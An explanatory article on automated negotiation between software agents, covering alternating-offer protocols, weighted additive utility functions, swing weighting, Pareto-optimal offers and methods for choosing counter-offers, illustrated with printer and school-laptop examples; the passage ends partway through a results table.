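# Weighted Utility Functions and Counter-Offers in Automated Negotiation

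## What a negotiating agent does in each round

In automated negotiation, computer programs called agents exchange offers for parties with different interests and must reach a deal before a deadline. An agent may buy parts for a factory, or bargain on behalf of one company department with another department's agent. Its owner sets its preferences and limits beforehand, and the agent chooses its own moves during the negotiation.

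An early worked example is British Telecom's procedure for quoting a customer the price of a new network. *Negotiation decision functions for autonomous agents* (Faratin, Sierra and Jennings, 1998) describes a system with an agent for each department involved. The customer service agent bargains with outside firms that check customers' credit, over the price of the check, its quality, the time it will take and the penalty for a broken contract. If the customer needs a custom network, the customer service agent also bargains with the design department's agent over time and quality. The design agent has to bargain with the legal department and sometimes with the surveyors.

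### Issues, options and offers

An issue is one matter the parties have to settle, such as the price or the delivery date. An option is one possible value of an issue, such as 86 euros or delivery in a month. An offer names one option for every issue, so three issues with ten options each allow a thousand offers. In *Automated Negotiation*, Jennings, Faratin and colleagues (2001) describe the possible offers as points in a space with one dimension per issue, where the agents search together for a point that all of them can accept.

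To compare offers, an agent assigns each one a utility, here a number from 0 to 1. It usually calculates this as a weighted sum of scores, one for each issue. Two agents will normally assign the same offer different utilities because a low price, for example, is good for the buyer and bad for the seller.

In most settings, each agent sees only its own numbers. Faratin and colleagues treated this as a basic fact about agents that belong to different firms. Such an agent does not know how the other side values an offer, how it chooses its moves, or what constraints it works under. At the outset, the agent does not even know whether a deal is possible.

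### Taking turns

A protocol is the set of rules for who may do what and when. The best-known protocol for two parties is the alternating-offers protocol. One agent makes an offer, and the other either accepts it or replies with a different offer, called a counter-offer. The first agent then has the same choice. This continues until one agent accepts, one walks away, or the deadline passes. A round consists of one move by each party, and the deadline N is the last round in which agreement is possible. A stacked version of the protocol extends the turn-taking to more than two agents.

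A protocol could also allow only "yes" and "no" as replies. Jennings and colleagues explain that this works badly because, after a "no", the proposer cannot tell what was wrong with the offer, how far apart the parties are, or which issue to move on next. A counter-offer provides some of that information, since it is a deal the other side would be happy with, but the proposer still has to infer the reasons.

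In the model of Faratin and colleagues, an offer binds its sender only until a counter-offer arrives. An agent that counters therefore gives up the current offer and may never receive another as good.

### The limit, the zone and a short haggle

An agent's reservation value is the utility it gets if the negotiation fails, and the agent should accept no deal worth less. *The current state of automated negotiation theory* (2020), a literature review, defines the term slightly differently, as the least favourable proposal that is still better than no agreement. When price is the only issue, both definitions give the same limit.

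Suppose two agents negotiate over a refurbished printer at prices from 60 to 110 euros. The seller's utility rises linearly from 0 at 60 euros to 1 at 110, and the buyer's falls linearly from 1 to 0 over the same range. If the sale falls through, a dealer will buy the printer for 70, so the seller's reservation value is 0.2. A shop sells the same model for 100, so the buyer's reservation value is also 0.2. Neither agent knows the other's alternative.

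The bargaining zone is the set of deals that are better than no deal for both parties, which here means any price between 70 and 100. Its width, Z, is what remains of the amount to be divided after both reservation values are met. The two utilities add up to 1 at every price, so Z is 1 − 0.2 − 0.2 = 0.6. The haggle might go like this:

| Round | Move | Price | Utility to seller | Utility to buyer |
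|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Seller offers | 110 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 1 | Buyer counters | 60 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | Seller counters | 98 | 0.76 | 0.24 |
| 2 | Buyer counters | 74 | 0.28 | 0.72 |
| 3 | Seller counters | 86 | 0.52 | 0.48 |
| 3 | Buyer accepts | 86 | 0.52 | 0.48 |

Both opening prices lie outside the zone. The seller then comes down by 12 euros at a time and the buyer goes up by 14. The seller's offer of 98 is the first worth accepting for the buyer, since its utility of 0.24 is slightly better than the 0.2 of no deal. But the buyer's agent counters because its own next offer would give the buyer 0.72. The seller's agent rejects 74 for the same kind of reason. When the seller offers 86, the buyer's agent accepts, because its next offer would have been 88, which is worse for the buyer.

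With a deadline of two rounds, the same moves would have failed because the steps were too small, even though the last two prices both lay inside the zone. A negotiation can also fail because there is no zone. If the dealer had promised the seller 105, no sequence of offers could have produced a sale. These two cases are hard to tell apart during a negotiation, because a party that concedes slowly may be near its limit or holding back.

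### Why two issues are harder than one

An offer is Pareto-optimal if no other offer is better for one party without being worse for another. Every price in the printer haggle is Pareto-optimal, because each euro one side gains is a euro the other loses. Negotiating on price alone may still be slow or lead to an unfair deal.

Suppose the agents also negotiate the delivery date, and the printer can arrive tomorrow or in a month. Having it tomorrow is worth 20 euros to the buyer, and fast shipping costs the seller 5 euros. The agents settle on 86 euros and delivery in a month. If they had agreed on 98 euros and delivery tomorrow, the seller would have been 7 euros better off (12 more in price, less 5 for shipping) and the buyer 8 euros better off (20 in value, less 12 in price). The first deal was inside the bargaining zone but not Pareto-optimal. The Pareto-optimal offers form the Pareto frontier,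 and an agent that cannot see the other side's utilities has to infer or guess which offers are on it.

### Three decisions at every turn

On each turn, an agent decides how much utility to ask for, which offer with that utility to send, and whether to accept the current offer instead.

The amount it asks for is its aspiration level, the least utility it will propose or accept for itself at that moment. In the haggle the seller's aspiration level went 1.00, 0.76, 0.52. The rule that lowers it from round to round, from an opening level to some target, is the concession schedule. The seller's schedule was linear: the same amount off every round. The main alternative is to give ground in steps of constant ratio, and here the vocabulary is treacherous, because "geometric concession" can mean either of two rules:

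- **Fixed-fraction geometric concession:** each round the agent gives up the same fraction of the distance left to its target. An agent that starts at 1.0 with a target of 0.2 and gives up half the distance each time goes to 0.6, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.25. It gets ever closer to 0.2 and never arrives.
- **Scaled geometric concession:** successive concessions have a constant ratio, and their size is set so that the agent reaches its target exactly at the deadline. With the same start, target and ratio of one half, and four steps to make, the agent goes to about 0.57, 0.36, 0.25 and 0.20.

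How far an agent is willing to concede matters most when the bargaining zone is narrow. An agent that won't accept a utility below 0.25 will miss a deal worth 0.22 to it, while one that will go down to 0.20 can still make that deal.

Once the agent has its aspiration level, it needs an offer with that utility. Only one price matches when price is the sole issue, but several offers can match when delivery is also negotiable. For example, a seller may be equally well off with 86 euros and delivery in a month or with 91 euros and delivery tomorrow, while the buyer is 15 euros better off with the second offer and so more likely to accept it. The number of such equivalent offers grows quickly as issues are added, and so does the value of an opponent model, the agent's running estimate of what the other side cares about.

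The buyer above followed the acceptance rule that Faratin and colleagues proposed. The agent accepts an offer if it scores higher than the counter-offer the agent is about to send, and otherwise sends the counter-offer. After its own time limit, it rejects everything. To apply the rule, the agent has to work out its counter-offer first, even on the turn when it accepts. An offer it turned down early can become acceptable later if the other side repeats it, simply because the agent's own demands have come down over time.

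### Where these rules come from

Economists first studied a different question, which was what deal two reasonable parties should reach. In *The Bargaining Problem*, Nash (1950) assumed two highly rational bargainers of equal skill, each fully informed of the other's preferences, and set the utility of no deal at zero for both. He then listed conditions for a reasonable outcome. No other deal should be better for both parties. If the situation is the same for both, they should gain equally. If they would pick a certain deal from a large set, they should still pick it when some of the other deals are removed. The only outcome that meets these conditions is the one that maximises the product of the two parties' gains over no deal.

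Nash illustrates this with a swap between Bill and Jack, who have goods but no money. Bill gives up a book, a whip, a ball and a bat for Jack's pen, toy and knife. By Nash's values, Bill gains 12 and Jack gains 5, and no other swap makes the product of their gains higher than 60. When the parties can pay each other in money, and money is a fair measure of utility for both, Nash's solution gives them equal profits. For the printer, that means a price of 85 euros, one euro from where the haggling ended.

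Nash's solution depends on his axioms, though. Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, showed that a different set of four axioms leads to a different unique solution. So a designer who wants an agent to reach "the fair deal" still has to choose an idea of fairness.

An agent still has to decide what to offer next. It cannot compute Nash's point, because that requires the other side's utilities, which are private. Faratin and colleagues had the same problem with the model they started from, Howard Raiffa's scoring system for two-party negotiation, which finds the best joint deal only if both sides disclose their scoring functions. They wrote that "it is not possible to optimize an unknown function". In their 1998 model, an agent instead tries to find a deal the other side will accept and to get as much as possible for itself. It uses formulas called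 tactics, which compute the next value for each issue from the time left, the resources left, or what the other side has just done, and it can mix several of them. Their experiments were far simpler than the British Telecom case, with one client, one server, price as the only issue and one tactic per agent. But the approach needs very little information and is quick to compute, which is an advantage because the search for an optimal strategy over all possible interactions grows exponentially, as Jennings and colleagues point out.

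No theory ranks the many possible tactics, so researchers turned to tournaments. The Automated Negotiating Agents Competition (ANAC) has taken place every year since 2010. Its organisers want to encourage better strategies for bidding, accepting and modelling the opponent, and to build up a shared set of test scenarios. The 2026 edition, which ended in Bremen in August, had separate leagues for agents that bargain with each other, agents that bargain with people, and agents that run a factory's purchases and sales in a simulated supply chain. The 2027 edition in Kyoto is due to add a league in which an agent and a person negotiate as a team against a third party. *Introduction to Automated Negotiation* (de Jonge, 2025) is a free textbook for newcomers that comes with a Python simulator. It began with three chapters in May 2025 and had eight by November 2026.

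## Writing the weighted utility function

The weighted sum that an agent uses to compare offers is called the additive utility function. For an offer x on m issues, it is

U(x) = w₁V₁(x₁) + w₂V₂(x₂) + … + wₘVₘ(xₘ)

Here x₁ is the option the offer names for the first issue, x₂ the option for the second, and so on. V₁ is the evaluation function for the first issue, which scores each option from 0 for the owner's worst to 1 for the owner's best. The weight w₁ is the share of total utility that depends on that issue. No weight is negative and the weights sum to 1, so an offer has utility 1 if it gives the owner the best option on every issue and 0 if it gives the worst on every issue.

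Faratin and colleagues took this form from Raiffa's scoring system, and researchers still use it. In *Towards General Negotiation Strategies with End-to-End Reinforcement Learning*, Renting, Moerland and colleagues (2024) trained an agent on randomly generated problems with 200 to 1,000 possible offers, all with utilities of this form. Computing U takes a line of code. Getting the scores and weights from the owner is harder, and most of the difficulty is with the weights.

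### Issues and options

Suppose the buyer is a school that wants thirty refurbished laptops and the seller is a dealer. They have to settle price, delivery and warranty, with three options for each:

| Issue | Best for the buyer | Middle | Best for the seller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | 6,000 euros | 6,600 euros | 7,200 euros |
| Delivery | 1 week | 3 weeks | 5 weeks |
| Warranty | 24 months | 12 months | none |
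| *Buyer's score* | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| *Seller's score* | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |

That makes 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 offers.

The list should include every issue that the owner cares about and that can vary between deals. If the school forgets the warranty, its agent will assign the same utility to a deal with a warranty and a deal without one, and will give up the warranty without getting anything in return. An issue can come off the list if both sides want the same thing. Faratin and colleagues cite a case of Raiffa's in which a police union and a city hall discovered, halfway through their talks, that both wanted the police commissioner fired. They quickly agreed on that and no longer had to bargain over it.

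### Scoring the options

The buyer scores price linearly: 7,200 euros scores 0, 6,600 scores 0.5, and 6,000 scores 1. A linear scale is reasonable for money over a small range, but it can be wrong for other issues. If the school plans to replace the laptops after eighteen months, the last six months of a 24-month warranty have no value to it, and a 12-month warranty should score about 0.67.

The UK Government Analysis Function's *An Introductory Guide to Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis (MCDA)* (2024) recommends building such a curve from midpoints. The owner first names the level whose value is midway between the worst and the best, then the level midway in value within each half. At each step the owner only has to judge when two improvements are equally good, which is easier than putting numbers on them. In the guide's example, a crisis service gains 50 points out of 100 when capacity rises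 from 80 to 100 calls an hour, but only about 10 when it rises from 180 to 200.

The owner can directly score options that are not quantities, such as the type of report a supplier sends. Faratin and colleagues also describe a smoother method for qualities that overlap. If a service is 0.75 "good" and 0.2 "fair", for example, its score is 0.75 times the score for good plus 0.2 times the score for fair.

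### Weighting the swing from worst to best

Asking "How important is price?" gives bad weights because the answer doesn't account for how much the price can vary in this negotiation. *Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases*, a British government guide, gives the example of choosing a family car. Most buyers would call safety very important, but if all the cars on the list are about equally safe, safety can hardly affect the choice and should have a low weight.

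Swing weighting asks a better question: how much is it worth to move this issue from its worst option to its best? The steps for the school are:

1. Start from the worst offer, which is 7,200 euros, five weeks and no warranty.
2. Ask which single issue the school would most like to move to its best option. It picks price, and that swing gets a rating of 100.
3. Ask how much the other swings are worth by comparison. The school rates delivery in one week instead of five at 60, and a 24-month warranty instead of none at 40.
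4. Normalise, which means dividing each rating by their total of 200. The weights are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2.

The dealer follows the same steps, starting from its own worst offer. Repairs are expensive for it, so it rates the warranty swing at 100, delivery at 60 and price at 40. Its weights are 0.5 for warranty, 0.3 for delivery and 0.2 for price.

Since price is one of the issues, the owner can check the other weights by converting them to euros. The price swing is 1,200 euros and has a weight of 0.5, so the school's weight of 0.3 for delivery means that delivery four weeks sooner is worth 0.3 / 0.5 × 1,200 = 720 euros to the school. By the same calculation, the long warranty is worth 480 euros. If the school would never pay 720 euros for faster delivery, the weight is too high.

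The euro values also show that the weights depend on the price range. Suppose the dealer will only discuss prices from 6,400 to 6,800 euros. The price swing is now worth 400 euros, while delivery and warranty are still worth 720 and 480. Dividing by the new total of 1,600 gives weights of 0.25, 0.45 and 0.30, so price is now the lightest issue instead of the heaviest. If the school still gives price a weight of 0.5 "because price matters most", its agent will value the faster delivery at only 240 euros. The agent would then refuse to pay 400 euros more for it, and the school would lose 320 euros of value.

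People make this mistake consistently. Fischer (1995), in *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models*, compared three ways of asking for weights in two experiments. Direct ratings of importance did not change with the range of the options. Swing weights did, and so did trade-off weights, which come from asking how much of one issue a person would give up for another. But both changed less than they should have. *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements* also found too little adjustment, with two methods. *An investigation of the range sensitivity of attribute weight* found that the analytic hierarchy process, a popular method that derives weights from pairwise comparisons, was significantly less sensitive to range than swing or trade-off weights.

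So swing weighting is better, but it probably still gives too much weight to issues with a narrow range. The check in euros helps, but it has its own bias. Fischer found that trade-off judgments put more weight on the most important issue than the other two methods did. If the swing weights and the euro check disagree, the owner should reconsider both.

A dozen issues are easier to weight in groups. The Government Analysis Function recommends weighting the issues within each group first, then weighting the groups against each other, and multiplying the two weights. If the school's warranty, with its weight of 0.2, were split into length and repair time, weighted 0.75 and 0.25 within the group, their overall weights would be 0.15 and 0.05.

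### The reservation value and deal-breakers

The last number is the reservation value, and the owner should calculate it with the same scores and weights. Suppose another dealer has quoted the school 6,600 euros, five weeks and a 12-month warranty. That quote has a utility of 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.35, so the school's agent should accept nothing below 0.35.

The alternative may lie outside the range of options. If the other dealer wants 7,800 euros but offers one week and 24 months, the price score continues along the line to −0.5, and the quote is worth −0.25 + 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.25. If there is no other dealer, the owner can use the utility of the worst offer it would still sign. Research experiments often skip this step. For instance, Renting and colleagues gave both sides a utility of 0 when they failed to agree.

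A weighted sum allows a good score on one issue to make up for a bad score on any other, but some options are unacceptable however good the rest of the offer is. If the school needs the laptops for an exam in three weeks, delivery in five weeks is useless at any price. Vente, Kimmig and colleagues (2020), in *Increasing negotiation performance at the edge of the network*, gave such options a value of −1,000 when the best possible offer was worth 100, so that no offer containing one could reach the reservation value.

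An agent can also work out deal-breakers from its own utility function. The best offer with five-week delivery is worth 0.7 to the school, so if the school's reservation value were above 0.7, its agent could rule out five-week delivery. Vente and colleagues let agents tell each other which options they had ruled out in this way. In about a million simulated negotiations, agents needed far fewer messages under this rule than under plain alternating offers, whether or not a deal was possible, and their deals were no worse.

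### Which offers are worth making

If the buyer and seller settle every issue at the midpoint, each gets a utility of 0.5. If they instead agree on the buyer's preferred price, the middle delivery date and the seller's preferred warranty, the buyer gets 0.5 + 0.15 + 0 = 0.65 and the seller gets 0 + 0.15 + 0.5 = 0.65.

We can find all the offers like this by dividing the buyer's weight on each issue by the seller's. The ratio is the utility the buyer loses for each unit the seller gains when the buyer concedes on that issue.

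| Issue | Buyer's weight | Seller's weight | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warranty | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Delivery | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| Price | 0.5 | 0.2 | 2.5 |

Start from the buyer's best offer and give way on the issue with the lowest ratio first, one option at a time, until there is nothing left to concede on it. Then move to the next lowest. This gives seven offers:

| Price | Delivery | Warranty | Buyer | Seller |
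|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6,000 | 1 week | 24 months | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 6,000 | 1 week | 12 months | 0.90 | 0.25 |
| 6,000 | 1 week | none | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| 6,000 | 3 weeks | none | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| 6,000 | 5 weeks | none | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| 6,600 | 5 weeks | none | 0.25 | 0.90 |
| 7,200 | 5 weeks | none | 0.00 | 1.00 |

These seven offers are the Pareto frontier. For each of the other twenty, one of the seven is better for one party and at least as good for the other.

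The order works because any other order leaves a trade that would benefit both sides. At the even split, the buyer has conceded half of the price range (ratio 2.5) while keeping half of the warranty (ratio 0.4). If the buyer gives up its half of the warranty, it loses 0.1 and the seller gains 0.25. If the seller then gives up its half of the price range, it loses 0.1 and the buyer gains 0.25. Both end up 0.15 better off, at 0.65.

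*Multi-Issue Negotiation with Deadlines* (2011) applies the same rule to issues that the parties can divide in any proportion. It assumes that each party knows the other's weights. In one example, two agents have two rounds to divide two pies, and each pie shrinks to half its size after the first round. The first pie is worth 1 to agent A and 2 to agent B, and the second is worth 2 to A and 1 to B. B makes the last offer, so if it waits it can claim both half-pies, which are worth 1.5 to it. A therefore has to offer B 1.5 in the first round. A does best by giving B three quarters of the first pie, which leaves A with 2.25. Giving B half of each pie would leave A with only 1.5. The calculation is fast even for very large negotiations, because the time it takes grows only in proportion to the number of issues.

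When the parties have to choose whole options, the rule can miss some Pareto-optimal offers. Suppose there are two issues with two options each, and the buyer's weights are 0.7 and 0.3 while the seller's are 0.6 and 0.4. Under the rule, the buyer first concedes the second issue, which gives the buyer a utility of 0.7 and the seller 0.4. The buyer then concedes both issues, which gives the buyer 0 and the seller 1. The rule misses the offer that concedes only the first issue, which gives the buyer 0.3 and the seller 0.6. Neither of the other two offers is better for both parties. If there are few enough possible offers, an agent can check them all.

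The gains in this example exist only because the parties' weights differ. If the seller had the buyer's weights, the two utilities would add up to 1 for every offer, and all 27 offers would be Pareto-optimal. A utility of 0.65 for each party also does not mean equal gains, because each scale has its own unit. A full point of utility is worth 2,400 euros to the buyer and 6,000 to the seller, so moving from the even split to this offer is worth 360 euros to the buyer and 900 to the seller.

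The buyer's agent cannot draw up this table by itself, since the seller's weights are private. Estimating them is part of choosing a counter-offer.

### What wrong weights cost

Suppose the school doesn't bother with weights and gives each issue one third. Its agent now assigns exactly 0.5 to seven different offers. With the true weights, they are worth very different amounts:

| Price | Delivery | Warranty | Buyer's true utility | Seller's utility |
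|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6,000 | 3 weeks | none | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| 6,000 | 5 weeks | 12 months | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| 6,600 | 1 week | none | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| 6,600 | 3 weeks | 12 months | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 6,600 | 5 weeks | 24 months | 0.45 | 0.40 |
| 7,200 | 1 week | 12 months | 0.40 | 0.45 |
| 7,200 | 3 weeks | 24 months | 0.35 | 0.35 |

The agent cannot tell the top offer from the bottom one, although the difference is worth 0.30, or 720 euros, to the school. The seller also does worse with the bottom offer, so the school's mistake can hurt both of them.

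Equal weights also distort the reservation value, though only slightly: the other dealer's quote scores 0.33 instead of 0.35. The larger errors come from comparing other offers with the quote. The agent would accept the bottom offer in the table, which scores 0.5 with equal weights but is really no better than the quote. It would also not prefer an offer of 6,000 euros, five weeks and no warranty to the quote, because both score 0.33, although that offer's true utility is 0.5.

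Smaller errors in the weights matter less. The British government guide gives an example with four policy options and four criteria weighted 25, 50, 10 and 15 per cent. Option A beats option C by 85 to 78.5. With weights of 20, 60, 10 and 10, C wins by 83 to 82.5, but someone who picked C when the first weights were right would lose only 6.5 points out of 100. An owner can run the same test before the negotiation by changing each weight a little and checking whether any offer crosses the reservation value or overtakes another by a wide margin.

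All this assumes that the agent applies the weights it receives. A program that computes U does so by construction, but a language model may not, so one has to check.

### When a weighted sum is valid

In an additive function, the option chosen for one issue has no effect on the utility that any other issue contributes. An additive function is therefore only right if the owner's preferences over some issues do not depend on how the others are settled, a condition called mutual preferential independence. The Government Analysis Function defines it as the trade-off between any two criteria staying the same whatever the level of a third. For the school, it means that if faster delivery is worth 720 euros with a long warranty, it is also worth 720 euros with none.

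The guide suggests listening for "it depends". If the owner cannot say what faster delivery is worth without knowing something about another issue, the condition probably fails. Correlation between issues does not by itself violate the condition. Dealers with higher prices may well offer longer warranties, and the school can still value price and warranty separately.

This fails, for example, if the parties add a fourth issue, whether the dealer installs the software, and the school's technician is away for the next five weeks. Laptops that arrive in one week without software sit in their boxes until the technician returns. Installation by the dealer doesn't help if the laptops arrive in week five, because the technician is back by then. Fast delivery together with installation is worth 1 on some scale, and the other three combinations are worth 0.

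No weighted sum fits these numbers. In any additive function, the utilities of "fast and installed" and "slow and not installed" must add up to the same total as those of "fast and not installed" and "slow and installed", because each pair contains every option once. Here the totals are 1 and 0. The closest weighted sum by least squares is wrong by 0.25 on all four combinations. An agent using it would pay the dealer for fast delivery without installation, which is worth nothing to the school.

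### Interdependent issues

Dependence of this kind is common in design. The value of a carburettor, for example, depends on the engine. It also makes good offers much harder for the agent to find. With an additive function, the agent can find its best offer by taking the best option on each issue separately. Sánchez-Anguix, Valero and colleagues (2016), in *Evolutionary-aided negotiation model for bilateral bargaining in Ambient Intelligence domains*, note that with interdependent issues there may be several local optima, offers that no small change improves even though a much better offer exists elsewhere. The ratio rule for the frontier no longer applies either, and *Multi-Issue Negotiation with Deadlines* notes that an agent then has to rely on approximate methods.

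The simplest remedy is to redefine the issues. The school can merge delivery and installation into one issue with six options (three dates, with or without installation), score all six directly, and go back to a weighted sum. This works well for a pair of issues but not for long chains of them, since merging five issues with ten options each would create one issue with 100,000 options.

If many issues interact, but each with only a few others, the owner can keep the weighted sum and add a term for each interacting group. A utility graph represents this structure with a node for each issue and links between issues that affect each other. *Using utility graphs to search for Pareto-optimal outcomes* (2025) uses hypergraphs, in which one link can join more than two issues, to search for Pareto-optimal deals in negotiations with far more issues than earlier methods could handle. It also connects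 the graph to preference elicitation, where this structure greatly reduces how many numbers are needed. For ten issues with ten options each, a complete table would need ten billion utilities. A weighted sum needs 100 scores and ten weights, and three interacting pairs would add 300 numbers.

A third approach is to approximate the utility function. *Eliminating issue dependencies in complex negotiation domains* (2010) replaces the true function with one that has no dependencies between issues, so that the agent can search quickly. A second procedure guards against bidding mistakes that the approximation would cause. The method assumes that real negotiations are usually "near linear". The installation example is not near linear, so an owner should first measure the approximation's error on some sample offers.

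The last option is to leave the function as it is and search it for good offers. Sánchez-Anguix and colleagues used a genetic algorithm, which keeps a population of offers and repeatedly combines and alters the better ones. Before the negotiation, it collects widely varied offers that are good for the agent, since different kinds of offer may suit the other side. During the negotiation, the agent also combines its own offers with the ones it receives. This method did about as well as one with access to every possible offer, while examining far fewer.

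For most purchases like the school's, merging one or two pairs of issues will be enough. The more complex methods are for negotiations where the owner keeps answering "it depends".

### When the owner's preferences are only partly known

An owner may not have the patience to answer all these questions, or may not know the answers, but the agent can often still compare offers using only a ranking. Suppose the school says only that the price swing matters most, then delivery, then warranty. Many sets of weights fit this ranking, from 1, 0, 0 to one third each. Under all of them, the offer of 6,000 euros, three weeks and no warranty is at least as good as the even split and better than the other dealer's quote, so the agent can prefer it without knowing the exact weights.

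Writing the function also requires knowing how much more one issue matters than another. With the ranking alone, the utility of that offer could be anywhere from 0.5 to 1. The school can narrow this range by considering whether it would rather have the best price with the worst delivery and warranty, or the worst price with the best delivery and warranty. If it has no preference, the weight of price must be 0.5, and the utility of the offer lies between 0.625 and 0.75. The true value is 0.65.

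Every such comparison is a linear inequality in the weights, so an agent can combine them with linear programming, a standard technique for optimising under linear constraints. It can compute the lowest and highest utility each offer could have given the owner's answers, and ask another question only if the answer could change what it does. If the owner's answers contradict each other, the agent can look for the weights that violate them least. In *Automated Negotiations under User Preference Uncertainty*, Tsimpoukis, Baarslag and colleagues (2018) used linear programming to negotiate for a user whose preferences are uncertain.

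If the agent can't ask any more questions, it has to pick one set of weights. A reasonable choice is the average of all the weights that fit the ranking, which for three issues is about 0.61, 0.28 and 0.11. These give price more weight than the school does, but they put the seven offers that tied under equal weights in the right order, from 0.75 for the best to 0.25 for the worst.

 

*Attribute weighting methods and decision quality in the presence of response error* uses simulations to compare equal weights, two ways of turning a ranking into weights, and weights from judged ratios such as the school's 100, 60 and 40. The simulated owner's judgments are unbiased but contain random error. Whether the ratios beat the rankings depended on the size of the error. So it makes sense to ask for ratios if the owner can give them with some confidence, and for a ranking if the owner would be guessing.

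## Choosing which counter-offer to send

Once an agent knows how much utility to ask for, it still has to pick an offer, and with several issues it usually has a choice. Suppose the school's agent has an aspiration level of 0.65 this round. Nine of the 27 possible offers are worth at least that much to the school:

| Price | Delivery | Warranty | Buyer | Seller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6,000 | 1 week | 24 months | 1.00 | 0.00 |
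| 6,000 | 1 week | 12 months | 0.90 | 0.25 |
| 6,000 | 3 weeks | 24 months | 0.85 | 0.15 |
| 6,000 | 1 week | none | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| 6,000 | 3 weeks | 12 months | 0.75 | 0.40 |
| 6,600 | 1 week | 24 months | 0.75 | 0.10 |
| 6,000 | 5 weeks | 24 months | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| 6,000 | 3 weeks | none | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| 6,600 | 1 week | 12 months | 0.65 | 0.35 |

The school's agent can compute the buyer's column but not the seller's. The last two offers are equally good for the school, but the dealer gets a utility of 0.65 from the first and 0.35 from the second, a difference of 1,800 euros on the dealer's scale. If the dealer's aspiration level is 0.5 at that point, the dealer will accept the first offer but reject the second, which uses up a round without a deal.

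### Asking for as little as the schedule allows

The simplest rule is to sort all offers by the agent's own utility before the negotiation, then in each round send the lowest-utility offer that meets the aspiration level. This takes almost no time and needs no information about the other side. When price is the only issue, the rule cannot be improved.

The rule does badly with several issues. At 0.65 it cannot choose between the two tied offers. At 0.70 it picks 6,000 euros, five weeks and a 24-month warranty, which is worth 0.70 to the school and 0.30 to the dealer. But 6,000 euros, one week and no warranty is worth 0.80 to the school and 0.50 to the dealer, so the agent asks for less than it could and is also more likely to be rejected.

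### Estimating what the other side would like best

A better procedure is to take every offer that meets the aspiration level, estimate the other side's utility for each, and send the one with the highest estimate. If two offers tie, the agent sends the one it prefers. If the agent uses the dealer's true weights, it sends the 0.80/0.50 offer at any aspiration level from 0.66 to 0.80, and the 0.65/0.65 offer at any level from 0.51 to 0.65. Both offers are on the Pareto frontier.

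The estimate can be rough. Of the two tied offers, the first gives the dealer a utility of half its delivery weight plus all of its warranty weight, and the second gives it half its price weight plus half its warranty weight. The first is larger whenever delivery and warranty together weigh more than price, which means price has less than half of the total weight. An agent that assumes equal weights therefore picks the right offer.

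An agent that assumes the dealer puts 0.6 on price and 0.2 on each of the other issues picks the wrong offer, because it estimates 0.4 for the bad offer and 0.3 for the good one. If the agent assumes the dealer has the same weights as the school, the two offers tie again and the agent finds no joint gains.

### Staying close to the other side's last offer

An agent can also do without an explicit estimate. Faratin, Sierra and Jennings (2002), in *Using similarity criteria to make issue trade-offs in automated negotiations*, start from the fact that the other side's latest proposal is acceptable to the other side, so an offer that resembles it has a reasonable chance too. If a seller has asked for 20 pounds, a client can assume that the seller would rather have 18 than 10. The agent makes a trade-off in two steps:

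1. Find the offers that have the same utility for the agent as its own previous offer.
2. Send the one that is most similar to the other side's last offer.

To measure similarity on one issue, the agent uses a criterion function h that gives each option a value between 0 and 1. The similarity of options x and y is then 1 − |h(x) − h(y)|. Some issues need several criteria. Colours, for example, can be alike in warmth but not in brightness. For these issues, the agent takes a weighted average of the similarities on each criterion. The paper rejects using the lowest similarity instead as too strict, because two options that agree on nine criteria out of ten would still count as very different.

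Suppose the dealer's last offer was its opening offer of 7,200 euros, five weeks and no warranty. An offer of 6,000 euros, three weeks and no warranty has similarities to it of 0, 0.5 and 1 on the three issues, which average 0.5. An offer of 6,600 euros, one week and 12 months has similarities of 0.5, 0 and 0.5, which average 0.33. The agent sends the first, which is the right choice. The average here equals the dealer's utility under equal weights, because the dealer's opening offer is also the best outcome for the dealer.

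Similarity starts to add information when the dealer changes its offer. If the dealer comes down to 6,000 euros and keeps the other two issues the same, the averages become 0.83 and 0.33. But the method depends on the dealer choosing its own offers sensibly. If its agent instead concedes on the warranty first and offers 7,200 euros, five weeks and 12 months, the averages become 0.33 and 0.5, and the school sends the offer that is worth only 0.35 to the dealer. The school loses no utility, since both candidates are worth 0.65 to it, but it may waste a round.

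Faratin and colleagues preferred using similarity over modelling the opponent for practical reasons. Opponent models are hard to build, an agent needs a separate one for each opponent, and they can be trusted only after many encounters. The group's search algorithm climbs step by step towards the most similar offer, and its average running time grows in proportion to the number of issues, but it requires additive utility functions.

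### Separating concession from the search for joint gains

A concession lowers the agent's own utility, but a trade-off does not. *Efficient Methods for Automated Multi-Issue Negotiation* (Somefun, Gerding and La Poutré, 2006) bases its strategy on this difference. A concession strategy sets the utility of the next offer, and a Pareto-search method picks an offer with that utility. The two work independently, so an owner can have the agent concede little while still looking for offers that suit the other side.

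The example is a subscription with a fixed fee and a price per article. Both parties can gain because they expect different numbers of articles. If the customer expects to buy 5 and the seller expects to sell 15, then cutting the fee by 10 euros and raising the price by 1 euro per article leaves each of them 5 euros better off by its own estimate, as long as the higher price doesn't reduce sales.

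The basic search method is orthogonal search. Of all the fee and price combinations that have the required utility, the agent sends the one closest in a straight line to the other side's last offer. Unlike the 2002 algorithm, this works with utility functions that are not additive. It can be very slow, though, so there is a faster variant:

1. Find the points on the agent's own line of equal utility that are closest to the other side's last two offers.
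2. If the latest offer is closer to the line than the one before, keep moving the price per article in the same direction as last time. Otherwise turn around.
3. Move the price by one step from the point that orthogonal search found, then set the fee so that the offer has the required utility.

The step grows as long as the direction stays the same and shrinks after a turn.

Somefun and colleagues ran 5,000 simulated negotiations for each setting, with a seller that lowered its aspiration level by a fixed amount each round. They measured how much more utility the customer could have had at no cost to the seller, so lower is better:

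| Customer's concession per round | Customer orthogonal, seller faster variant | Both faster variant | Both pick at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 3.6 | 20.0 | 18.8 |
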